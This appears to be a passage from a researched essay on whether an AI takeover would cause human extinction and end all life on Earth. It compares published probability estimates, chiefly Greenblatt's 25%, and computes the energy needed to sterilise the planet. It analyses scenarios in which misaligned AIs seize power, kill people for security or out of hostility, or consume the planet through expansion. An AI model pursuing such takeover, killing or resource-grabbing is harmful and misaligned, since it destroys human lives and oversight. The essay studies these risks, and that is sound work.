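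*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares an AI's position with present-day conservation, in which the species under pressure are those that are a burden to preserve. People may not notice that they are harming a species, may fail to coordinate to protect it, or may not want to tolerate the damage it does to them. A superintelligence should have little trouble noticing or coordinating, so only the third reason would remain. People could do an AI a great deal of damage while it was still weak. The rest of nature never threatens the AI, but it occupies a planet that the AI may want later.

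### Whether nature would outlast people

*If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* (plex, 2024), a page written for AISafety.info, argues that nature couldn't be expected to recover if an AI killed everyone, because the AI would still be there, competing with plants and animals for sunlight and matter. Many people find some comfort in the thought that nature would recover if humanity destroyed itself in other ways, such as nuclear war or climate change, and that trees would grow through the ruined cities once the radiation or carbon dioxide had subsided.

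plex compares this with what people have already done, since nearly 90% of plant growth on land is now under direct human influence. An AI could go much further. Under each square metre of the Earth's surface lie millions of tons of rock and metal that nothing on the surface uses. An AI with an unlimited appetite for resources could mine the planet away, fire the material into space, and build structures there to collect most of the Sun's energy. plex expects such an AI eventually to leave no Earth at all.

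The comparison with people is better evidence that an AI would destroy ecosystems than that it would destroy all life. When cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen more than two billion years ago, they poisoned much of the existing life, but microbes that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and animal guts. An AI might also have no use for most of the planet. The Earth consists mainly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, so an AI could run out of some rarer element its machines needed long before it had used up the rest. But mirrors and frames for collecting sunlight need little besides common metals, and an AI could want the planet just to build them.

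Greenblatt replied in the comments that he found the page annoyingly confident. He thinks a misaligned AI might well spare people, out of slight kindness or because of trade with other powerful beings. He thinks similar arguments apply to nature, insofar as people or aliens care about it. If people survived with even a tiny share of the resources, they could preserve some nature themselves.

plex answered that the page was about something else. It concerned only the cases in which an AI does wipe out humanity, and claimed that in those cases it would wipe out nature too. This is a better argument than it first appears, because extinction is itself evidence about the AI. If people died because the AI wouldn't give up a billionth of its resources for them, it probably wouldn't give up more than that for frogs. Greenblatt's reasons for expecting survival mostly apply to AIs that this narrower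 claim leaves out.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, suggested an exception. Many people value conservation, and it may be a fairly simple goal to train into an AI, so a somewhat misaligned AI might end up valuing it. If such an AI could not reliably seize power without killing everyone, it might do so and then spare nature, which had never threatened it. plex put the chance of nature surviving human extinction by AI at less than 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt guessed about 1%, partly because he was unsure of his own reasoning, and wasn't confident that plex's number was too low.

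An estimate that nature would survive less than one in a thousand human extinctions caused by AI looks too low. Suppose that one in three of these extinctions came from AIs killing for security or out of hostility, and the other two from industrial expansion. For the estimate to hold, the AIs that killed for security or out of hostility would have to spare nature in less than about one case in 330. Nobody knows enough about their goals to be that sure, though most of them might well cover the planet with machines.

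Cotton-Barratt gave nature a much better chance, in the tens of percentage points, if an AI killed most people. In most of those scenarios, the AI keeps a small number of people alive, so humans don't go extinct.

An AI that cared about people might not care about the rest of nature. If it gave weight to what existing beings want, it would have a reason to spare a chimpanzee, which wants things, but perhaps none to spare a moss. An AI that hated suffering might even want to end wild nature, where most animals die young. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a person could also see the end of all life as an improvement if they think the world contains more bad than good, for example because wild animals suffer, and expect it to stay that way. Such a person would need to know which kind of extinction a warning was about before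 deciding how bad it would be.

### What it takes to sterilise a planet

In *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, the physicists Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) examined how hard it would be for an asteroid, an exploding star or a burst of gamma rays to kill all life. They concluded that such a disaster could do so only by heating the oceans. Their test case was the tardigrade, a microscopic eight-legged animal that can survive cold, radiation and the vacuum of space. An asteroid that blotted out the Sun would not affect life around volcanic vents in the deep ocean. Radiation would not reach life at the vents either, because a dose strong enough to kill tardigrades under more than a few metres of water would already have boiled the water above them.

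The heat required is the mass of the oceans, times the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, times the rise in temperature. For a rise of 100°C that is

1.35 × 10<sup>21</sup> kg × 4,184 J/kg°C × 100°C ≈ 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules.

An asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> kilograms to deliver that much. Only 19 known asteroids are that heavy, and the physicists estimate that such impacts happen at most about once every 100 trillion years.

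Tardigrades are a poor test of how much heat life can survive. Sloan and colleagues relied on reports that tardigrades can survive 150°C for a few minutes, but those animals were dried. *Thermotolerance experiments on active and desiccated states of Ramazzottius varieornatus* (Neves, Hvidepil and colleagues, 2020) tested one of the hardiest species. Half of the active, wet animals died after a day at about 37°C, and none survived a day at 40°C. Dried animals did better, with 94% surviving an hour at 70°C, but none survived a day at that temperature. *An evaluation of thermal tolerance in six tardigrade species* likewise found that most active tardigrades survived only mild heat.

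Tardigrades in the sea are wet, so warming the ocean from its present average of about 4°C to 40°C would probably kill most of them, and that takes only about a third of the energy needed to bring it to the boil. The estimate is uncertain because, as *Modelling extreme desiccation tolerance in a marine tardigrade* (Sørensen-Hygum, Stuart and colleagues, 2018) points out, biologists know very little about how marine species cope with stress. Some bacteria and other microbes are much tougher. Neves and colleagues note that tardigrades only endure extremes, whereas some microbes have heat-stable proteins and grow best in the heat. Boiling the oceans is therefore a more sensible threshold for microbes than for the animals that Sloan and colleagues had in mind.

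People could not come close to killing all life on Earth, even if they tried. Torres imagines an AI that is told to bring about world peace and launches every nuclear weapon to destroy the biosphere, since without people there can be no war. If each of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads had a yield of one megaton, more than most of them have, together they would release about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> joules, a ten-millionth of the energy needed to heat the oceans by 100°C. The fallout and smoke would kill many plants and animals, but not the microbes at the bottom of the sea.

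An AI in the middle of an industrial expansion could release enough energy to boil the oceans. If its power supply started at today's level and doubled every year, it would have released the necessary 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules after about 19 years. Its waste heat would be enough to warm the surface by 10°C nine years earlier, so people outside shelters could die long before the oceans boiled. Sloan and colleagues mention that a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapour from a warming ocean traps still more heat, might cut the energy needed by a factor of about a hundred. The AI would then need six or seven fewer doublings, though they caution that the details are unknown.

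Even boiling the oceans might leave something alive. Heat takes on the order of ten thousand years to penetrate a kilometre of rock, so any microbes living that deep would be protected for a long time. Blocking the sunlight would be even less effective. A Dyson sphere could end farming and kill the forests, but Sloan and colleagues think life could persist around volcanic vents for something like a billion years even if Earth lost the Sun altogether. Many vent animals breathe oxygen produced by plants and algae, so they might die out, but some vent microbes don't need oxygen.

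The surest way to kill everything is to take the planet apart. Separating all of Earth's matter against its own gravity would take about 2.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, 400,000 times the energy needed to heat the oceans. The sunlight falling on Earth would take some 40 million years to supply that much, but an AI with a complete Dyson sphere would collect it in under a week. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* adds that an AI might cool its surroundings almost to absolute zero, because computers can run more efficiently in the cold. That would also end all life once the planet's own heat was gone.

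All life would end only if an AI transformed the whole planet or set out to kill everything, as the berserkers in Fred Saberhagen's stories do. Hardly anyone has suggested a motive for deliberately killing everything. An AI might want to sterilise a region to keep its machinery clean, but it could do that without killing the microbes deep in the crust. It might even spread life by accident if it left bacteria on its spacecraft.

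### Living things as information

An indifferent AI might still keep some organisms alive to learn from them. Evolution has tested an enormous number of molecules and body plans over billions of years, and a newly powerful AI might find uses for them in chemistry or engineering. It might also study life on Earth to predict what aliens would be like. But if it wants only information, a record of these organisms might be enough.

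Much of the record would take up little space. Suppose the AI stored one genome for each of ten million species, each genome a billion letters long. At two bits a letter, they would take up 2.5 petabytes, or about a hundred large hard drives. Genomes alone would leave out a lot, including how individuals differ, how animals behave, and how species depend on one another. The AI could add films, chemical measurements and frozen cells and still need far less room than a forest takes up.

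In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued its own history could preserve human brains, or a digital file of how their atoms were arranged, without keeping anyone alive.

The argument is at least as strong for nature. An AI could still read a beetle species' genome after the species had died out, and if it could grow new beetles from frozen cells, it would lose little by letting the wild ones die. As long as frozen cells could be revived, life would not quite have ended, even if nothing was growing anywhere on Earth.

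Collecting the record would take time, however. Biologists have not described most of the species on Earth, and an AI would have to find the rest before it destroyed them. A patient AI without rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, so it could do a thorough survey if it expected to learn anything from it. An AI in a race might skip the survey. An AI might also keep a few living ecosystems in case it had recorded the wrong things, since it couldn't go back and measure a forest that no longer existed. A few enclosed valleys would be enough, and they wouldn't need to include people.

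## Combining the estimates into a probability

Estimating the probability of extinction given a takeover requires putting a number on each way people could die and each reason an AI might spare them, then combining the numbers. Ryan Greenblatt did this in 2025 in his notes for Redwood Research. He estimated that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone and would, on average, kill about half of the people now alive. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort", but they list most of the inputs, so readers can substitute their own guesses.

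### What Greenblatt counts

Greenblatt counts an event as a takeover if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. He leaves out cases where AIs gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deal, and cases where uploads hold an appreciable share of power. People would probably be more likely to survive in those cases, so a definition that included them should give a lower chance of extinction given takeover.

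His 300-year limit for extinction excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out. He counts people whom an AI uploads without their consent as dead, unless they would be fine with it on reflection.

The strict biological definition doesn't count uploads as survivors. Greenblatt's 25% would rise to about 33% if only uploads remained in a tenth of the futures in which he counts people as surviving, and to about 44% if only uploads remained in a quarter of them. He expects most AIs that spare people to keep them physically alive, because that takes few extra resources and is what people want. One reader thought uploading more likely, because an AI could trade uploads to more kinds of buyers.

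### Rebuilding the 25%

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because other powerful beings would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or racing a rival. The chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough is therefore

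0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly 70%.

He then adjusts for perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on people. A motive that strong would probably outweigh impatience or a race, so he lowers the overall chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the 68% to 72%. He also makes a small adjustment because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

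Greenblatt doesn't explain how he got the 15%. It equals the chance that the AI has no motive at all to spare people, and he says that expansion by such an AI would kill everyone. If that is where the 15% comes from, an AI whose motive is too weak may kill most people but leaves some alive.

He adds a 4% chance that an AI kills everyone because it actively wants to, and a 5% chance that the takeover itself does so. The 5% applies only to futures in which expansion doesn't cause extinction. If we treat the 4% as independent of the rest, the total is

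1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22.

Greenblatt gives a combined probability of about 25% without showing the calculation. Adding the three risks gives 24%, but that counts some futures twice.

For expected deaths, he assumes that about 35% of people die on average in the futures without extinction:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

This figure averages over very different futures, so it isn't a forecast that half of humanity will die. Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), finds a death rate near 35% implausible and thinks a takeover would more plausibly kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%.

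### Changing one input at a time

Greenblatt's estimate can be written as a formula. Let *m* be the chance that the AI has some motive to spare people, and *s* the chance that such a motive keeps at least a few of them alive through the expansion. Let *a* be the chance that an AI kills everyone because it wants them dead, and *t* the chance that the takeover itself kills everyone. Then

P(extinction given takeover) = 1 − *ms*(1 − *a*)(1 − *t*).

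Setting *m* at 85%, *s* at 100%, *a* at 4% and *t* at 5% reproduces the 22%. Each row below changes only one of these values.

| Input changed | New value | Extinction given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Some motive to spare people (*m*) | 95% | 13% |
| Some motive to spare people (*m*) | 50% | 54% |
| Some motive to spare people (*m*) | 10–15% | 86–91% |
| The motive keeps someone alive (*s*) | 80% | 38% |
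| Active wish to kill everyone (*a*) | 8% | 26% |
| Takeover itself kills everyone (*t*) | 20% | 35% |

The 10–15% value comes from a commenter on the Redwood Research notes, who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but couldn't go any higher. The commenter gave 1% to concern that comes from training, 1% to compensation from branches of reality where people kept control, and 5–10% to trade with aliens of any kind. Changing that one input moves the result from likely survival to nearly certain extinction.

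Some readers would also change the other inputs. One thought Greenblatt's default should be reversed, because whatever else the AI could do with a galaxy would normally outweigh a small preference for people. Someone who agreed would set *s* far below 80%. Another reader thought killing people to make the takeover easier was by far the most plausible route to extinction, which would mean a higher *t*. A third worried that an AI might start a nuclear war to seize power quickly. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the reader accepted that his own information was out of date.

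The formula is about equally sensitive to all four inputs. Making any one of them ten percentage points worse for people raises the chance of extinction by eight or nine points. The chance of a motive, *m*, matters most because people disagree about it so much. Greenblatt's estimate and the commenter's differ by more than 70 points, and halving that gap would do more to settle the question than working out *a* exactly.

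### Reasons that overlap

Greenblatt later gave separate figures for the two kinds of motive. In the comments on his notes, he put the chance that an AI would care enough about people to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on them at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it a sufficient incentive at about 75%. If the two are independent, the AI has at least one of them with a probability of

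1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84,

which is almost the same as his original 85%. But if an AI that cares about people always lives in a world where trade would have protected them anyway, caring adds nothing and the total is only 75%. Extinction is then 32% likely instead of 24%.

They overlap to some extent, as Greenblatt agreed when a reader asked. If he came to think that people, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less kindness from AIs and fewer rescuers willing to trade with them. A single discovery about how naturally kindness arises could therefore lower both numbers.

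The 75% also assumes that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody offers it more for a different outcome. If both conditions hold two times out of three, and trade gives no protection otherwise, then trade protects people half the time. Even if this protection is independent of the AI's own concern for people, the chance that the AI has any motive to spare them falls to about 68%, and the chance of extinction rises to 38%.

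The reader who asked about the overlap thought trade should get at most 50% and an AI's own niceness at most about 25%, and would personally put niceness much lower. Even at those upper limits, extinction is 43% likely if the two are independent and 54% if they overlap completely.

Overlap between the causes of death matters less. On Greenblatt's figures, the total is about 19% if the 4% for AIs that want people dead lies entirely within the futures where people die anyway, and about 23% if it lies entirely outside them.

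Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something about as bad to them, from roughly 25% to 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. The formula gives a total of 32% if he meant extinction from expansion alone, but if he meant extinction from all causes, his overall estimate hasn't changed. He said that much of the revision came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

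### What other estimates are conditional on

Other people's estimates range from less than 1% to near certainty, partly because they are estimates of different things. In the discussion under Hutchinson's essay, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated the probability that the human species would survive disempowerment. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) estimated the probability of extinction without assuming a takeover.

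| Estimate | Assumes | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Takeover | Everyone dead within 300 years | About 25% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover | More than half of humanity dies | About 50% |
| Levin, 2026 | Takeover | Share of people who die, on average | About 89% |
| MacAskill, 2026 | Disempowerment | No humans left by 2100 | Under 50%, perhaps 20% or less |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Superintelligence built with present methods | Everyone dies | Near certainty |
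| Tournament's AI specialists, 2022 | Nothing | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Nothing | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

Christiano's 50% comes from dividing two of his other estimates. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 11%. One reader pointed out that takeovers might also kill people later. If that added three percentage points, the result would be 14/22, or 64%. But Christiano had said that nearly all the takeovers he expected would happen within the ten years. His 50% is for most people dying, and he gave no separate figure for extinction, so it doesn't contradict Greenblatt's 25%.

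John Clark Levin started with three outcomes that don't assume a takeover. He gave 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant of humanity in a zoo, 8% to an AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. He then wrote that expected deaths given a takeover come to around 89%, without showing the calculation. The average for the three outcomes is only about 33%, if half of humanity dies in the middle case:

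0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.63 × 0 = 0.33.

To get 89%, we have to divide 0.33 by 0.37, the chance of the two deadly outcomes. Levin therefore seems to have assumed that a takeover happens in all of the 37% and none of the remaining 63%.

That excludes takeovers with few deaths, such as one in which an AI quietly gained control of governments and companies and then left people alone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths would fall to 0.33 / 0.47, or 70%. If they made up 20, the figure would be 58%, not far from Greenblatt's. Levin does argue that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, so it is odd that his conditional figure omits the first possibility.

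His 89% isn't a probability of extinction either. Dividing 29 by 37 gives 78%, but that figure includes futures in which the AI keeps a few people captive.

MacAskill assumes a milder event than Greenblatt does. He put the chance that the species continues beyond 2100 after disempowerment at more than 50%, and maybe at 80% or more, but he thinks that in most such cases people in general would feel "pretty fine" about it. Someone who considered only violent takeovers would presumably expect fewer survivors. MacAskill's 2100 cutoff also matters, because if an AI kept people alive until 2150 and then killed them, he would count that as survival and Greenblatt would count it as extinction.

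Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction includes the takeover, so they must think extinction is at least as likely once a takeover has happened. The formula also gives a high probability if *m* is close to zero. If *m* is 1%, for example, extinction is 99% likely whatever happens during the takeover. They therefore don't need to assume that an AI would hate people or kill them to win.

The tournament also asked about catastrophes in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI specialist put the chance of one by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster at 2.13%. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that about 25% of such catastrophes would end in extinction according to the specialists, and about 18% according to the superforecasters. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the person with the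 median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

The specialists' 25% is the share of catastrophes that end in extinction, not the share of takeovers, so it doesn't directly support Greenblatt. Terrorists could cause a catastrophe with an AI-designed virus while people stayed in charge, and an AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity. Extinction would be more common among takeovers than the 25% suggests if terrorists caused many of the catastrophes and rarely killed everyone, and less common if most takeovers killed few people. The tournament also counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained, even if an AI was keeping them alive.

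### Mixing up the conditions

Even people who read Greenblatt's notes carefully could miss what his 25% assumed. One had to go back through them to check whether the conclusion was conditional on a takeover, and Greenblatt then added the words. The overall risk of extinction from takeovers is

P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover).

Someone who thinks a takeover is 10% likely and accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given a takeover should put the risk of both at 2.5%. Attendees at a summit on AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their number matches Greenblatt's, but it isn't conditional on a takeover and it includes futures in which people survive.

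A low overall estimate may also come from doubts about a different step. A critic understood Joshua Achiam of OpenAI to put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone by 2032 at about one in a million. The critic asked him whether he thought that sufficiently powerful AI wouldn't exist by then, that it wouldn't take over, or that it would take over and leave survivors. Any of these views could explain such a low estimate, but only the last concerns the step from takeover to extinction.

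Dividing one published estimate by another can also go wrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put his "p(doom)" at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at at least 9%. A listener divided the second figure by the first and concluded that Buterin must see at least a 75% chance that doom, if it happens, means extinction by 2050. The listener thought this far too high and contrasted it with Christiano's equivalent figure of less than 43%.

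But Christiano divided the risk differently. The 43% comes from dividing his 20% chance that most people die, for any reason, by his 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. Less than half of that 46% could come from takeovers. The listener's own figures were 10% for extinction by 2050 and 60% for doom, a ratio of 17%. The listener may expect people to survive most kinds of doom, or may just expect most of the doom to come after 2050.

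The word "doom" adds to the confusion. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample was tiny and self-selected, but people who use the word that way can be expected to give a high ratio of extinction to doom.

A subtler mistake is to estimate how many misaligned AIs would care about people, and then use that number for the ones that take over. Suppose half of all misaligned AIs have slight concern for people. If 10% of these take over, compared with 30% of the rest, only a quarter of takeovers involve an AI with slight concern:

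(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25.

The commenter who gave at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would have any concern for people argued similarly that developers who managed to make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover too. This argument is much less convincing if the AI's concern arises by accident.

### Treating guesses as measurements

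Estimates that agree may rest on the same argument. MacAskill expects survivors for much the same reasons as Greenblatt, starting with how few resources an AI would need to keep people alive. If that argument were wrong, both estimates would have to change, so averaging them as though they were independent would count the argument twice.

The way someone divides up the problem can also change the answer. Yudkowsky has warned that people who split an event into many stages often make it look too unlikely, because they don't adjust the later stages enough for the earlier ones having happened. In Greenblatt's calculation, the event split this way is survival, which requires several things to go right. Adding three more ways for everyone to die, each with an independent chance of 5%, would raise extinction from 22% to 34%. Someone who instead listed ten reasons for an AI to spare people, each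 with an independent chance of 10%, would find a 65% chance that at least one applied. Neither list is evidence until its author has checked that the items are separate and that the small probabilities are actual estimates, not just numbers chosen to mean "unlikely".

Christiano asks readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He says he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Numbers are still useful, though one reader of Greenblatt's notes doubted that anyone knows enough to put a number on the question. They show where Greenblatt and his critics disagree, which words like "plausible" would hide. But the difference between 22% and 25% means nothing, and even the difference between 25% and 40% could come from a single guess about trade.

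The wording of a question can matter far more than that. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. When it asked for a percentage, the median was 5%. When it offered a scale of odds with examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. Greenblatt and Christiano have thought about the subject for much longer than most people in that survey, but they have no past takeovers to check their guesses against.
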